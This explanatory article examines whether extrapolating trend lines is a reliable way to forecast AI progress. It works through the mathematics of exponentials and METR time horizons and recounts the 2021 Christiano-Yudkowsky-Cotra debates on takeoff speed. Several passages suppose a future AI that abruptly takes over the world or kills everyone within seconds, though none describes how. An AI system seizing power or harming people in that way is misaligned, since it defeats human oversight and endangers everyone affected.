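# Can trend extrapolation be trusted in AI forecasting?

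## What trend extrapolation is and how the dispute arose

Trend extrapolation is forecasting a quantity by fitting a simple curve to its past values and extending the curve. The best-known case in computing is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In artificial intelligence (AI), forecasters extend curves for the computing power used in training, test scores, and the length of the tasks that systems complete.

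Researchers disagree about how much to trust these extended curves. Gradualists expect AI to improve fairly steadily and measurably, up to and past human level, though possibly quickly. Others expect surprises because they think important developments often come from causes that no tracked trend shows, so extrapolation misleads about the developments that matter most.

### Curves and measures

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. The time it takes to double is its doubling time. If a quantity starts at N₀ and doubles every T months, then after t months it stands at N = N₀ × 2^(t/T). A quantity that starts at 1 hour and doubles every 6 months goes through four doublings in two years and stands at 16 hours:

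| Months elapsed | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value in hours | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Logarithm of the value (base 2) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

On an ordinary graph, the middle row makes a curve that grows ever steeper, while the bottom row rises by one at each step and makes a straight line. A logarithmic scale builds this conversion into the axis by giving equal multiplications equal distances, so the step from 1 to 2 takes up as much room as the step from 8 to 16. In symbols, log₂N = log₂N₀ + t/T, which is a line with slope 1/T. Most of the "straight lines" in AI forecasting are drawn on such a scale. Their slopes matter a good deal, because the quantity in the table would reach 64 hours after two years with a doubling time of 4 months, but only about 11 hours with a doubling time of 7 months.

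The formula's only input is time, but a real trend depends on its drivers, the causes that keep it going, such as spending, computing power or research effort. Anyone who extends the line assumes that these drivers will keep working together much as before. When a driver runs short, growth often follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts like an exponential and then levels off. Its inflection point is where growth begins to slow.

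A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size, the amount of data it was trained on and the computation used to train it. In the usual form, the part of the error that training can remove shrinks by the same proportion each time the computation rises tenfold. The formula does not include time, so a forecaster who wants to know what models will do in a given year must also forecast how much computation developers will buy by then.

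Most measurements of AI ability come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that let researchers compare systems. A percentage score cannot pass 100, so its curve must eventually flatten. The time horizon avoids that ceiling by expressing ability as a length of task. The evaluation organisation METR keeps its current measurements on a page titled *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which gives horizons for success rates of 50% and 80%. The 50% horizon is the task length, measured in human experts' working time, at which METR predicts an AI system will succeed half the time.

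Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the calculation. METR runs each model around eight times on each task, times people on the same tasks, and fits a curve that gives the probability of success from the logarithm of the human time. The curve is a logistic one, the commonest kind of sigmoid. If t is the human time, the probability is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b ln t)),

where a and b are the two numbers that the fit supplies for each model. The probability is one half where a = b ln t, so the 50% horizon is e^(a/b). Asking for 80% instead divides that figure by 4^(1/b). With b equal to 1, for instance, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of 4 hours. This S-curve describes one model across tasks of different lengths. The trend over time appears only when someone plots the horizons of many models against their release dates, and there METR (2026) reported a steady exponential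 increase.

A discontinuity is a jump in a measured quantity. Its size is the number of years the same increase would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. If a quantity has doubled every year and then rises a thousandfold in one step, that is about ten doublings, so the discontinuity is about ten years. The size therefore depends on the curve the analyst fitted to the years before the jump.

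When forecasters have no curve to extend, they often use a reference class, a set of past cases that gives them a base rate for a new one. Someone who wants to know whether a new technology will arrive abruptly might count how many earlier technologies did. The answer depends on which technologies they count, and that choice became contentious in the dispute over AI.

### From the 2008 debate to the 2021 conversations

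The dispute began over takeoff, the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, describes takeoff as AI going from a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one. According to the group, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. CeSIA's textbook chapter *Takeoff* distinguishes timelines, which concern how long it will be until advanced AI arrives, from takeoff, which concerns what happens after that.

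In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether generally intelligent AIs could improve themselves very quickly. Their debate took place in blog posts that make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*. According to the blogger Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), Hanson expected gradual change like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, while Yudkowsky expected the process to take between a few hours and a few years.

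The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano later took over the gradualist side. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that slow takeoff is more likely than fast takeoff. He defined it, in a way that can in principle be checked, as world output doubling over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. By Alexander's figure, world output now doubles about every 25 years, which means growth of just under 3% a year. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year would require 100%. A "slow" takeoff that lasted four years would therefore count as moderate on Bostrom's scale and still be far faster than any economic change on record.

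On 14 September 2021 Yudkowsky typed out his objections to Christiano's essay as he read it, and Christiano then joined him for a live argument. They disagreed even about how to describe the two scenarios. The essay had described fast takeoff as growth that accelerates from 3% a year to 3000% without stopping at 30%. Yudkowsky replied that he expected no year of 3000% growth. He mainly expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until an AI kills everyone within seconds. He was willing to use Christiano's definition for the argument if an AI converting the solar system over a few days counted as the first one-year doubling.

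Ajeya Cotra joined Yudkowsky and Christiano for a second, longer conversation on 20 and 21 September. *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* lists Yudkowsky at MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), Christiano at ARC (the Alignment Research Center) and Cotra at Open Phil (the grantmaker Open Philanthropy). All three worked on the risks of advanced AI and thought it could transform the world.

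MIRI, which published the logs almost unedited, summarises the two main positions on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Christiano held that the technology for AGI essentially existed already, in systems such as OpenAI's language model GPT-3, and that developers would scale it up over the coming decades with gradual and predictable effects. Yudkowsky held that nobody yet knew how to build AGI, that its arrival was hard to predict, and that once someone worked out how to build it, AGI would probably surprise people and quickly become capable of saving or destroying the world. Cotra had written a well-known forecast of AGI, the "biological anchors" report, based on the amount of computation in brains and in evolution. She leaned towards Christiano but spent much of the conversation looking for a question that the two men would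 answer differently.

One of her attempts came close. She asked each of them how likely the leap to vastly superhuman AI was to take about two hours, and how likely it was to take about two years. Christiano ruled out two hours, because an AI that could make the leap in two hours would come after one that needed two years. Yudkowsky agreed about the order but disputed whether the two-year system would arrive more than two years before the two-hour one. If it didn't, the faster system would appear before the slower one had finished, and nobody would get the long warning that Christiano expected.

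The argument then moved to styles of forecasting, where the question about trends took its present form. Christiano said that he would extrapolate trends everywhere, and he invited Yudkowsky to pick any quantity and bet against him. Yudkowsky declined. He said he would not necessarily predict a break in a dataset that already had two years of trend. He thought that some trends in a large collection would break upward, but he could not say which, and he might buy insurance against such breaks across the whole collection if Christiano sold it cheaply enough. Yudkowsky said that Christiano "seems to think the world is well-organized and predictable in certain ways". He thought their real disagreement was about "messy stuff Suddenly Popping Up one day". When that happened, he expected to admit that he had not predicted it, and he expected Christiano to say that somebody could have.

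Christiano said this did not describe his view. He was not expecting the future to be neat, and he did not see why a messy world should favour Yudkowsky's conclusion over his own. Cotra added that Yudkowsky presented his view as the more open one, although it picked out a narrower range of futures in which powerful AI arrives soon. Alexander reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff a probability of about one third. The path Christiano expected was also steep. He sketched a series of doublings in AI output that each take a year until AI takes over the work of improving AI. The next doubling then takes six months, and the one after that takes three.

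Christiano and Yudkowsky spent much of the rest exchanging reference classes. According to Alexander, Christiano favoured the Industrial Revolution, chess engines, ships and world output, while Yudkowsky favoured nuclear weapons, Bitcoin, the Wright brothers and the evolutionary step from chimpanzees to humans. Alexander calls this "reference class tennis", and he thinks neither man entirely avoided it.

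### Three questions about a line

The speakers in 2021 disagreed partly because they were often answering different questions. Suppose the table above gives the 50% time horizon of the best AI system on software tasks, so the latest system has a time horizon of 16 hours.

The narrowest question is whether the measured trend will continue, that is, whether the best system six months from now will reach 32 hours on tasks of the same kind. Anyone who can run the tests can find out. Christiano and Yudkowsky hardly differed on whether trends would continue over short periods. When offered "Moore's Law on trend" for the next three years as a sample forecast, Yudkowsky said it would be his forecast too.

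How well the trend line reflects the systems' abilities is a separate question. A horizon of 16 hours on software tasks does not necessarily mean that a system can take over two days of an engineer's work, let alone two days of anyone else's. In a note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) reports that horizons on visual computer-use tasks, where a system has to work from what is on a screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter than those on software and research tasks. At that ratio, a 16-hour horizon would shrink to about 10 to 24 minutes. Yudkowsky had raised the same issue about GPT-3 when he asked which metric would capture the change in quality that many people felt between GPT-2 and GPT-3.

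A forecaster could be right about the horizon and about what it means for a system's abilities, and still be wrong about whether firms will use the system, how governments will respond, or whether anything dramatic will follow. In the first of the two conversations, Yudkowsky remarked that inputs do sometimes turn smoothly into outputs, but not usually when the steps run from technology to cognition to impact. His example was vaccines. People could already design a vaccine in a day, he said, and the rest of the delay was bureaucratic, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change little.

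The two men's forecasts for world output show how different these questions can be. Yudkowsky distrusted trend lines as a guide to AI, yet he expected world output to stay on trend until the world abruptly ended. Christiano, who trusted them, expected output growth to accelerate sharply years earlier, because he was extrapolating a different trend, the growth of AI itself.

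## The case for trusting trends

Christiano's reasons for trusting trends start from how people find improvements in the first place, and they make up an argument in five steps:

1. Valuable improvements usually take a lot of work.
2. Where the returns are large, many people look for improvements, so they find the cheap, large gains early.
3. Progress in a big field is then the sum of many small advances, whose separate ups and downs largely cancel out.
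4. The first version of a new technology is poor and matters to the world only after long improvement.
5. So a measure that many people work to improve will grow steadily for as long as their effort does.

The claims about work, crowds and first versions are generalisations from the history of technology. The cancelling out follows from arithmetic, but only if the advances are small and mostly independent. Each of these claims could be true of aircraft or semiconductors but not of AI.

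### Hard work and crowded fields

In the follow-up discussion with Ngo and colleagues that began on 23 September 2021, Christiano based his view on two beliefs, either of which makes a sudden leap unlikely. The first is that doing something valuable generally takes a lot of work, which he called a strong empirical fact about technology. The second is that bigger returns bring more people to a problem, a fact about sociology of which he was slightly less sure. If large gains take years of work by many people, no small group can suddenly produce one. If some large gains take little work, the many people looking have probably found them already, while the field was young and the gains were worth less. A leap would need an exception to both beliefs, which would be an easy idea with a large payoff that few people have looked for.

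Christiano's essay *Takeoff speeds* applied the same reasoning to investment, in a passage that came up in the first debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano. Suppose someone can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Christiano argued that six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worth raising half as much to train an AI that could merely transform the world, because its owners would have had six months of absurd profits. Investors who foresee those profits will fund the weaker system first.

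Christiano also used crowding to explain AlphaGo, the program from the AI company DeepMind that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Yudkowsky often cited it as a surprise. Christiano replied that a jump like AlphaGo's is what happens when a large laboratory moves into a field where a single programmer had been setting the standard. He did not expect the same in an industry that had already spent trillions of dollars on research. He said he would generally be surprised if research produced something worth far more than it cost, although even a tenfold return would not surprise him in a case picked out for its success. He would move towards Yudkowsky's view if total research spending went from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year. Money that arrives so fast reaches problems that nobody has worked on yet.

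Yudkowsky granted that things often take a lot of work, but he thought Christiano's view also required several parties to spend $10 billion each before anyone spent $100 billion, and the first $10 billion to buy a good part of the benefit. In his experience, advances very often came from places with too little investment for two groups to be trying the same thing. He pointed out that companies were spending billions on better software before AlphaGo, but no other team of similar size and with similar hardware was building anything like it.

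This is a weakness in the argument, because how crowded a field looks depends on how broadly one defines it. AlphaGo belonged both to computer Go, which few people were working on when DeepMind arrived, and to the software industry, which was crowded. A forecaster who knows only that AI as a whole is crowded can't be sure that the area where the next advance will come is crowded too.

### Many small advances

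Averaging does most of the work in turning a crowd of researchers into a straight line. The law of large numbers states that the average of many independent quantities tends to lie close to its expected value. Suppose a field makes n independent advances in a year, and each adds m units of progress on average, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of s. The year's total then averages nm and has a standard deviation of s√n. As a share of the average, the spread is

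s√n / nm = (s/m) / √n,

which shrinks as n grows. Take two fields that both average 100 units of progress a year, one from 4 advances and the other from 400, and let the advances vary a lot, so that s equals m:

| | 4 advances a year | 400 advances a year |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of one advance | 25 | 0.25 |
| Standard deviation of one advance | 25 | 0.25 |
| Average progress in a year | 100 | 100 |
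| Standard deviation of a year's progress | 50 | 5 |
| Range within one standard deviation | 50 to 150 | 95 to 105 |

If the sizes of the advances follow an exponential distribution, with many small advances and a few large ones, the field with 4 advances a year makes at least double its usual progress about once in 24 years. In the field with 400, such a year would be 20 standard deviations above the average, so it will practically never happen. Both fields have the same long-run trend, but only the second field's record looks like a line.

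The researcher Carl Shulman made this argument most fully, in the continuation of the talks between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky. He said that the ideas and technologies people have explored so far, including those in computer science, are spread out evenly enough that the law of large numbers holds as a first approximation when thousands or millions of people contribute. He expected AI progress to accelerate wildly once AI began to improve its own hardware and software. But he thought it unlikely that a single algorithm with no cruder predecessors would also bring a massive jump in performance just as that acceleration was starting, which he called a "separate, additional miracle".

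Shulman did allow for some uneven progress. A field is disproportionately likely to pass any given milestone during an unusually large advance, because large advances account for more of the total progress. His example was AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that turned the field towards neural networks running on graphics chips. Christiano thought such advances already mattered less than they once had. He estimated that the LSTM, an older design, would have trailed the transformer, the design behind GPT-3, by only about a factor of three in language modelling, or between one and two doublings, if researchers had kept fixing its problems.

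The averaging is less secure than the table makes it look, because AI's advances are not independent. Developers draw on the same chips, the same investors and one another's papers. When every pair of advances has a correlation of ρ, the relative spread becomes

(s/m) × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n).

If the correlation between advances is only 0.1, the spread in the field with 400 advances is 32% of the average instead of 5%, and in the field with 4 it is 57%. Having a hundred times as many advances would then reduce the spread by less than half, and adding more could never bring it below √0.1, or about 32%. A single advance as large as all the others combined would also break the pattern, and nobody can rule one out by counting researchers.

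Even perfect averaging only keeps each year's progress close to what one should expect for that year. The expected amount can still change from one year to the next, so the gradualist also needs the effort behind the trend to continue.

### Poor first versions

Gradualists argue that a smooth record of small advances is still informative when a new kind of AI appears, because first versions are too bad to change the world immediately. In Cotra's summary of Christiano's position, new things do happen, but they start out as small, shoddy prototypes and have a big impact only after a lot of investment and research, as aircraft did in the decades after the Wright brothers' first flight. Nate Soares of MIRI, describing Christiano's view in the discussion between Christiano and colleagues, said that AI's equivalent of the first flight was AlexNet, and that the field was now in the slow grind from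 human flight to commercially viable flight.

Christiano thought the size of a jump depended mainly on whether developers build the first version of a technology before or after the point at which it would be a very big deal. He thought they build it somewhat before. His example was Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, which had come out a few weeks earlier. Yudkowsky thought it had appeared at a surprisingly high level. Christiano called it a demonstration weak enough to be almost useless, and he guessed that its value would climb quickly to some starting point below $10 million a year and then double every year. Ten doublings from $10 million make about $10 billion. A product on that path would end up very large, but anyone following its revenue would have years of notice.

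The claim about first versions is the hardest to generalize across technologies. As Rob Bensinger of MIRI objected, a prototype's quality depends on how the technology works. Weak prototypes in other industries therefore don't establish that the next one will be weak.

### Lines that people push on

Technologies have thousands of measurable properties, and no gradualist expects all of them to change smoothly. In the talks between Christiano and colleagues, Cotra said that Christiano expected continuity in quantities that many people are trying hard to improve, such as the cost of travelling a mile, but not in quantities that almost nobody is working on, such as how high a machine could fly before there was an aircraft industry.

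Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who took part in the follow-up discussion, put this more carefully in the comments on the 2021 conversations. He limited the claim to measures that people put a lot of effort into improving, which he expects to grow relatively continuously. In his view, a trend deserves more trust when more effort goes into the measure, provided the effort stays on its own trend. The reason, he wrote under the transcript by Christiano and colleagues, is that people working to improve a measure have already taken the easy gains. When a commenter there listed the petroleum boom that began around 1850 as a discontinuity, Shah answered that petroleum use will jump whenever it replaces a worse fuel, since nobody had been trying to maximise it. He asked whether there had been a jump in something people did care about, such as their ability to heat a home or travel a long way.

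Christiano had used the same distinction on the hardest case for his side. Chimpanzees and humans have similar brains, yet only humans build spacecraft, so a small change in design seems to have produced an enormous change in ability. *Takeoff speeds* answers that evolution was optimising for reproductive success, not useful intelligence. Animals change continuously on the measure being optimised, while their other traits can change very fast. Developers work directly on making AI useful, so Christiano expected its usefulness to rise much more steadily. Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance because it gives a reason why AI's path could differ from evolution's without deriving what that path would be. He has a point, since the explanation removes a counterexample but adds no positive evidence that AI progress will be smooth.

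Shah's rule applies to AI only if people put heavy effort into making AI powerful, and into having it automate AI research, before any system is strong enough to change the world's course by itself. Shah stated this prediction separately and based it on what AI researchers were already trying to do and how far their systems seemed from such power. If the prediction failed, the rule could still be true, but it would not apply to the systems that matter most.

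### Ordinary years

Gradualists also appeal to experience. In the September conversation, Christiano said that, on his general reading of history, extrapolation does extraordinarily well compared with other ways of forecasting. For a first guess at whether a prediction will come true, he would ask whether it extends a trend and how far into the future it reaches, giving less credit to more distant predictions. He offered this view as an impression and gave no count of forecasts that would let others check it.

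He also pointed out that batteries, solar panels, robots, computers and microscopes improve every year without surprising anyone. He told Yudkowsky that trends do break in some years, but boring years are so common that any sensible forecaster must start by assuming the next year will probably be boring. He therefore thought Yudkowsky must be using much the same baseline for every technology except AGI, and he wanted to know what made AGI the exception. He also said publicly that he expected progress in machine learning to become less jumpy as the field grew.

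Accuracy in ordinary years can't settle the dispute, however. If a technology jumps once in 25 years, a forecaster who always predicts an ordinary year will be right 96% of the time but will miss the jump that people remember.

The gradualists in the follow-up discussion relied on base rates to choose a starting probability for a jump. Shah imagined a random sentence generator producing the claim that Alice, a real person in the United States, has a fake skeleton hidden in her home. Somebody who knows nothing else about Alice should give this a probability below 10%, because most people have no such skeleton. Learning that she loves Halloween should raise the probability a little, and learning that she runs a haunted house every year should raise it a lot. Shah thought he knew AI only as a stranger knows Alice. He started from about 5% for a jump, a figure assumed for the sake of argument,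 and saw no detail about AI that should move him far from it. He would have changed his estimate if he had come to think that general intelligence was a different kind of thing from what neural networks already do, much as nuclear weapons relied on physics that earlier bombs did not use.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, resisted putting the probability of a sudden leap in AI above 5%. If he went higher because the leap sounded plausible and depended on unknown facts about the subject, he did not see how he could refuse the same odds to countless startups that also have plausible stories about revolutionising their industries. The investor Peter Thiel had made a great deal of money, he said, but had also backed many startups with big plans for physical technology, and Karnofsky thought none had come close to achieving them.

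Richard Ngo, an AI researcher in the same discussion, distinguished three ways that precedents such as solar panels and startups could inform forecasts about AI. First, past technologies might resemble AI in some deep way, though he found the case against relying on this fairly compelling. Second, they provide evidence about people, because they show how rarely anyone makes a great leap of insight. If one path to AGI needs such a leap and another does not, the path without it is more likely. Third, they might show that forecasters tend to exaggerate how different a new technology will be from earlier ones. The last two points support the gradualist more strongly, because people will build AI even if nothing else about it is familiar.

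### Fast growth on a smooth curve

The argument allows for very fast growth. Christiano's test for a slow takeoff requires a complete four-year doubling of world output before the first one-year doubling. If output grows by 10%, 20%, 30% and 45% in successive years, then by 70% and then by 100%, the path passes because output multiplies by about 2.5 in the first four years. A path of 3%, 5%, 10% and 25%, followed by 100%, fails because output rises by only about 49% in the four years before the one-year doubling. Growth speeds up every year on both paths, but the test requires several years of obvious upheaval before the fastest change begins.

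Christiano even argued that a slow takeoff means AI will have a larger impact sooner, because weaker systems will transform the economy before the strongest ones exist. Yudkowsky objected that this holds only if one counts back from the arrival of superintelligence. People who expect a slow takeoff usually place AI's large effects later when they count from the present.

Christiano expects the upheaval to come first because of how AI will take over the work of improving AI. He told Yudkowsky that AI will overtake human researchers when it is roughly as fast as they are. If human researchers double AI's output every year, an AI that needs ten years for the same doubling will change little, but one that needs about a year will begin to take over their work. An AI that doubles its output every ten seconds could be the first to do so only if AI went from far slower than people to far faster with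 nothing in between. The argument is sound if AI's speed at improving AI rises gradually, but that trend is itself in dispute.

If each doubling in Christiano's sketch kept taking half as long as the one before, the doublings from the 6-month one onward would take 12 months in total (6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12). In theory, output would pass every finite level within a year, although physical limits would stop it at some point. A gradualist's growth curve can therefore become almost vertical, as long as it has no jumps.

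### Schrittwieser and Hammond

By 2025, some gradualists were arguing directly from measurements of AI's ability to work alone. Julian Schrittwieser, an Anthropic researcher who had earlier worked on AlphaGo, published the essay *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* on his website in September 2025. He compared reactions to AI with the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, when many people dismissed the doubling of cases because there were still few of them. In the same way, he wrote, people see AI make programming mistakes and conclude that it will never program as well as a person, although AI programming at all was science fiction a few years earlier.

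Schrittwieser relied on METR's time horizons and on GDPval, OpenAI's test of work tasks from 44 occupations. Both showed consistent improvement, so he thought it would be extremely surprising if progress suddenly stopped. He extended the trends to forecast that models would work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026, that at least one model would match human experts across many industries by the end of 2026, and that models would frequently outperform experts on many tasks by the end of 2027. He added that extending straight lines on graphs probably gives a better picture of the future than most experts do. He takes for granted most of what Christiano had tried to explain. He says little about why the lines are straight, so readers have few ways to tell when they are about to bend. But his forecasts have dates and thresholds, which make them far easier to check than anything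 the two sides agreed on in 2021.

The economist Samuel Hammond took the extrapolators' side in *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), an essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank in Washington. He sees the habit of underestimating AI's pace as a case of "exponential blindness", and he compares AI to a tsunami. In his analogy, the sea had already drawn back strangely far from the shore when ChatGPT appeared in 2022, but most people on the beach carried on as before. Most have since left, but some still ignore the official forecasts and believe they can ride out the wave in a high-rise.

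His main example is a preprint by researchers at the University of Pennsylvania. Simple extrapolation suggested that the length of task AI can reliably perform was doubling every five to seven months, but the researchers argued that this apparent exponential was really an S-curve about to level off. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models the day the preprint came out, and according to Hammond, these models stayed on the exponential and in effect debunked the paper. The new models are evidence against a plateau that had already begun, but they cannot show how long the trend will continue, because an S-curve also looks exponential in its early stages.

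## The case for expecting surprises

Yudkowsky, Bensinger and Soares objected that trends look more dependable in retrospect than they were for the people who had to forecast with them, and that whatever keeps other technologies on trend may not do the same for general intelligence. They made these arguments in the September conversation, which MIRI (2021) published on 25 November, and in the discussions before and after it.

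### Lines drawn afterwards

Yudkowsky said that after any event, someone can look back and find a line that passes through it, so the past seems more orderly than it did to those living in it. If AI abruptly transformed the world and anyone survived, he expected someone to fit a hyperbola to a chart that included the last three years and announce that everything had gone according to trend.

Suppose a quantity is 1 in year 0 and 2 in year 10. The exponential 2^(t/10), which doubles every ten years, fits both values. So does the hyperbola 20 / (20 − t), which grows without limit as year 20 approaches.

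| Year | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 | 1.4 | 2 | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| Hyperbola | 1 | 1.3 | 2 | 4 | 20 |

In year 5 the curves differ by about 6%, which measurement error could easily hide. By year 19 they differ by a factor of more than five. An analyst who waits until then can call either outcome "on trend", and choosing the measure afterwards gives the analyst even more freedom. Yudkowsky said that someone could make the atomic bomb look like business as usual by plotting destruction per dollar spent across the whole weapons industry instead of destruction per bomb.

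Yudkowsky also thought that gradualists five million years ago would have dismissed the idea that brains could overtake evolution. Even 20,000 years ago, he thought, they would have pointed out that hominids could eat only as much food as their niche offered, and that handaxes were unimpressive compared with livers and wasp stings. Christiano replied that by 20,000 years ago change was already wildly fast by earlier standards, and that somebody extending that acceleration would have expected a transformation within tens of thousands of years. Yudkowsky doubted that he could have made that forecast without already knowing the outcome.

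The hindsight argument counts against trend lines chosen after the event, but not against forecasts whose measure, curve and date were fixed beforehand. Christiano had offered to make such forecasts, and he noted that the graph of Go programs he relied on dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. Hindsight can also exaggerate surprises, because people can pick a measure that makes an event look like a jump, such as destruction per bomb for the atomic bomb.

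### Curves that nobody plots

Yudkowsky accepted that people who extend a trend line often predict that line correctly, as he had seen them do for solar power and computer chips. He objected that graphs show the surface effects of deeper causes, and that a cause missing from the graph can overturn what the forecaster infers from it. He thought the roboticist Hans Moravec had made this mistake by leaving algorithms out of his forecast of AI.

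His other example was the futurist Ray Kurzweil. As Yudkowsky remembered it, Kurzweil projected that the cost of a computer equal to a human brain would fall from $1 million in 2025 to $1,000 in 2035 and $1 in 2045, halving about once a year. Yudkowsky asked him whether superintelligent machines might shift the graph, and Kurzweil answered that such machines were how it would stay on trend. But human engineers produced that trend, and it gives no reason to expect that much better engineers would keep to the same pace.

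World output is a poor warning of sudden changes in AI for the same reason that it is smooth. Yudkowsky said that it adds up more small things than almost any other measure, and that production passes through so many stages that a large improvement in one hardly moves the total. To adapt a case he gave, suppose that making computing hardware accounts for 2.5% of world output and then quadruples. World output rises by only 7.5%. A forecaster who watched the total would see a good year for the economy and miss that AI developers now have four times as much new hardware.

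Christiano asked whether Yudkowsky had considered any other cases where surface trends hide a deep change, or only AGI. He found it odd to believe in one such hidden truth about AGI and none about anything else. He also thought the important curve could be plotted, because researchers can measure how well AI improves AI without human help. He expected that ability to rise continuously. The warning about hidden causes is also hard to apply, because Yudkowsky could not say in advance which graphs to distrust.

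### Investors and regulators

Christiano's argument about investment assumes that people who foresee a profit act early, which spreads a change over time. Yudkowsky doubted that real people behave this way. On 20 September 2021, he noted that markets were falling over the troubles of Evergrande, an indebted Chinese property developer, which he had read about several weeks earlier. If far-sighted investors smooth out changes, he argued, prices should have declined gradually as the news spread, or at least moved sooner. Financial markets have many more participants and lower barriers to entry than the car or chip industries. If even they react late, he saw no reason why AI's economic effects should arrive early and smoothly.

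Christiano replied that the market had dropped 1.5% between Friday's close and Tuesday's opening, after drifting down 2.5% over the previous two weeks. Yudkowsky agreed that 2% was close to noise and said he had meant the wider swings around Evergrande. Neither man showed how much of either decline was due to Evergrande.

Share prices jump when news arrives, even if every investor is reasonable and far-sighted. If investors all learn that a $100 share will be worth $80 next month, they sell now, and the price falls at once. An abrupt fall is therefore no evidence that investors were foolish, though Yudkowsky can still complain that they reacted late. Data centres and research teams take time to build, so spending on them can grow steadily even while share prices jump.

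He also pointed to options, which are contracts that pay out if a price moves far enough. Options on wild swings aren't cheap, he said, because markets jump more often than they would in a world of ideal agents. Christiano answered that people pay extra for protection against a crash because they value money more in a crash, and that jumps are much rarer than one would infer from option prices.

Yudkowsky also expected regulators to keep half-capable AI out of activities such as house building, so that it would barely affect world output until an AI could bypass the existing economy altogether. He said that a car that drives itself well in 99% of road situations is almost worthless economically, though a more sensible society might build new cities where such cars were the only ones on the road. Cotra and Christiano replied that huge gains could come from industries that regulators mostly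 leave alone, such as software and hardware research, manufacturing and shipping logistics. If they are right, regulators would delay some of AI's benefits, but its progress would still be visible.

### Physics and impact

Bensinger questioned whether the history of technology has any bearing on AI. He imagined an algorithm, different from current methods, that could reason about science as well as a person without much computing power. A universe where this algorithm exists should have the same record of ship sizes, bridge lengths and explosive yields as one where it doesn't, so he couldn't see how the record would help anyone tell which universe they were in.

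Bensinger illustrated this with a thought experiment set in 1800. An alien announces that totally new physics will one day let people build bombs that can destroy cities. How likely is the first such bomb to also ignite the atmosphere or otherwise destroy the Earth? Bensinger would put almost no weight on the history of boats, telescopes and steam engines, because the answer depends on how the bomb works. He thought that even a small amount of uncertain reasoning about the physics would be more useful. Nor did he think it helped to know, as Ngo argued, that great leaps of insight are rare. That might suggest that people will find an easy route to the bomb before a hard one, but it doesn't help predict the size of the explosion.

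Bensinger granted that the first AGI will be poor compared with later ones. He thought Christiano's argument also required it to be unimpressive compared with earlier AI, and he knew of no physical mechanism that would guarantee this. Soares described their side's view similarly, saying that a future AI could just start being generally intelligent, as the Wright brothers' aircraft could just start flying.

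Shah replied that if new discoveries in field after field very rarely have a large immediate effect, people can infer that something not yet understood makes sudden impact rare everywhere. He preferred this inference to treating each field as separate and learning nothing about the next one. People are ignorant of many things, he said, and he saw little harm in assuming one more unknown cause. Bensinger accepted the form of the argument but doubted that it was strong enough to make a sudden leap seem absurd.

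Shah's starting figure of 5%, which he used for both AI and the bomb of 1800, is odds of 1 to 19. Bensinger said he would not be confused by someone who gave Yudkowsky's kind of scenario 25%, or odds of 1 to 3. To move from 5% to 25%, a forecaster needs evidence that is about six times as likely if a jump is coming as if it isn't (19/3 ≈ 6.3). To reach 50%, the forecaster needs evidence that is 19 times as likely.

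Bensinger thought human beings were evidence of that strength. Human brains can do particle physics even though they evolved without any need for it, and he expected AGI to generalise in the same way. He said that once people know they are building something like a new human, the base rate for technologies that take over the world no longer matters. He compared relying on it to standing in a bookshop and worrying that most shops don't sell books. Shah eventually agreed with Bensinger about the bomb, but still doubted that AGI or the human brain involved anything comparable to the new physics behind it.

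### Elephants, chimpanzees and people

Yudkowsky's main precedent for a sudden gain is human evolution. Natural selection works by adding a fairly small number of genes, yet hominids whose ancestors had been selected for chipping handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting one another went on to build nuclear plants. He concluded that a small change in design can bring new abilities in many fields at once. Christiano's main answer was that evolution had not been selecting for useful intelligence. The two also disagreed about what had changed in the brain.

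Yudkowsky noted that elephants' brains weigh three to four times as much as human brains. He argued that if extra brain tissue were enough to produce intelligence, elephants or large dinosaurs should have become intelligent first, because a large animal spends a smaller share of its energy on a given amount of brain. He inferred that hominids had better neural algorithms, which increased the benefit of each added synapse.

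Christiano thought the difference between chimpanzees and humans was mostly brain size. He said that elephants need big brains to operate big bodies, and that chimpanzees are exceptionally clever animals. Brains had been growing faster and faster among both primates and birds, so he argued that whatever set off the growth came long before humans. He thought elephants might well have made the same transition within 100 million years if primates had not done so first. He also extrapolated the relation between brain size and intelligence among living people to a brain the size of a chimpanzee's, which gave a result about four standard deviations below the human average, or an IQ of 40. Yudkowsky objected that people with an IQ of 40 mostly have damaged brains, so they don't show what a scaled-down human would be like.

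Cotra then pointed out that Yudkowsky had argued for better algorithms somewhere between dinosaurs and humans, but not for a major innovation between chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky agreed that his model did not require one there in the same way. He said that about 95% of what hominids had and dinosaurs lacked should already have existed in the last common ancestor of chimpanzees and humans, although he still expected many changes to brain circuitry after that.

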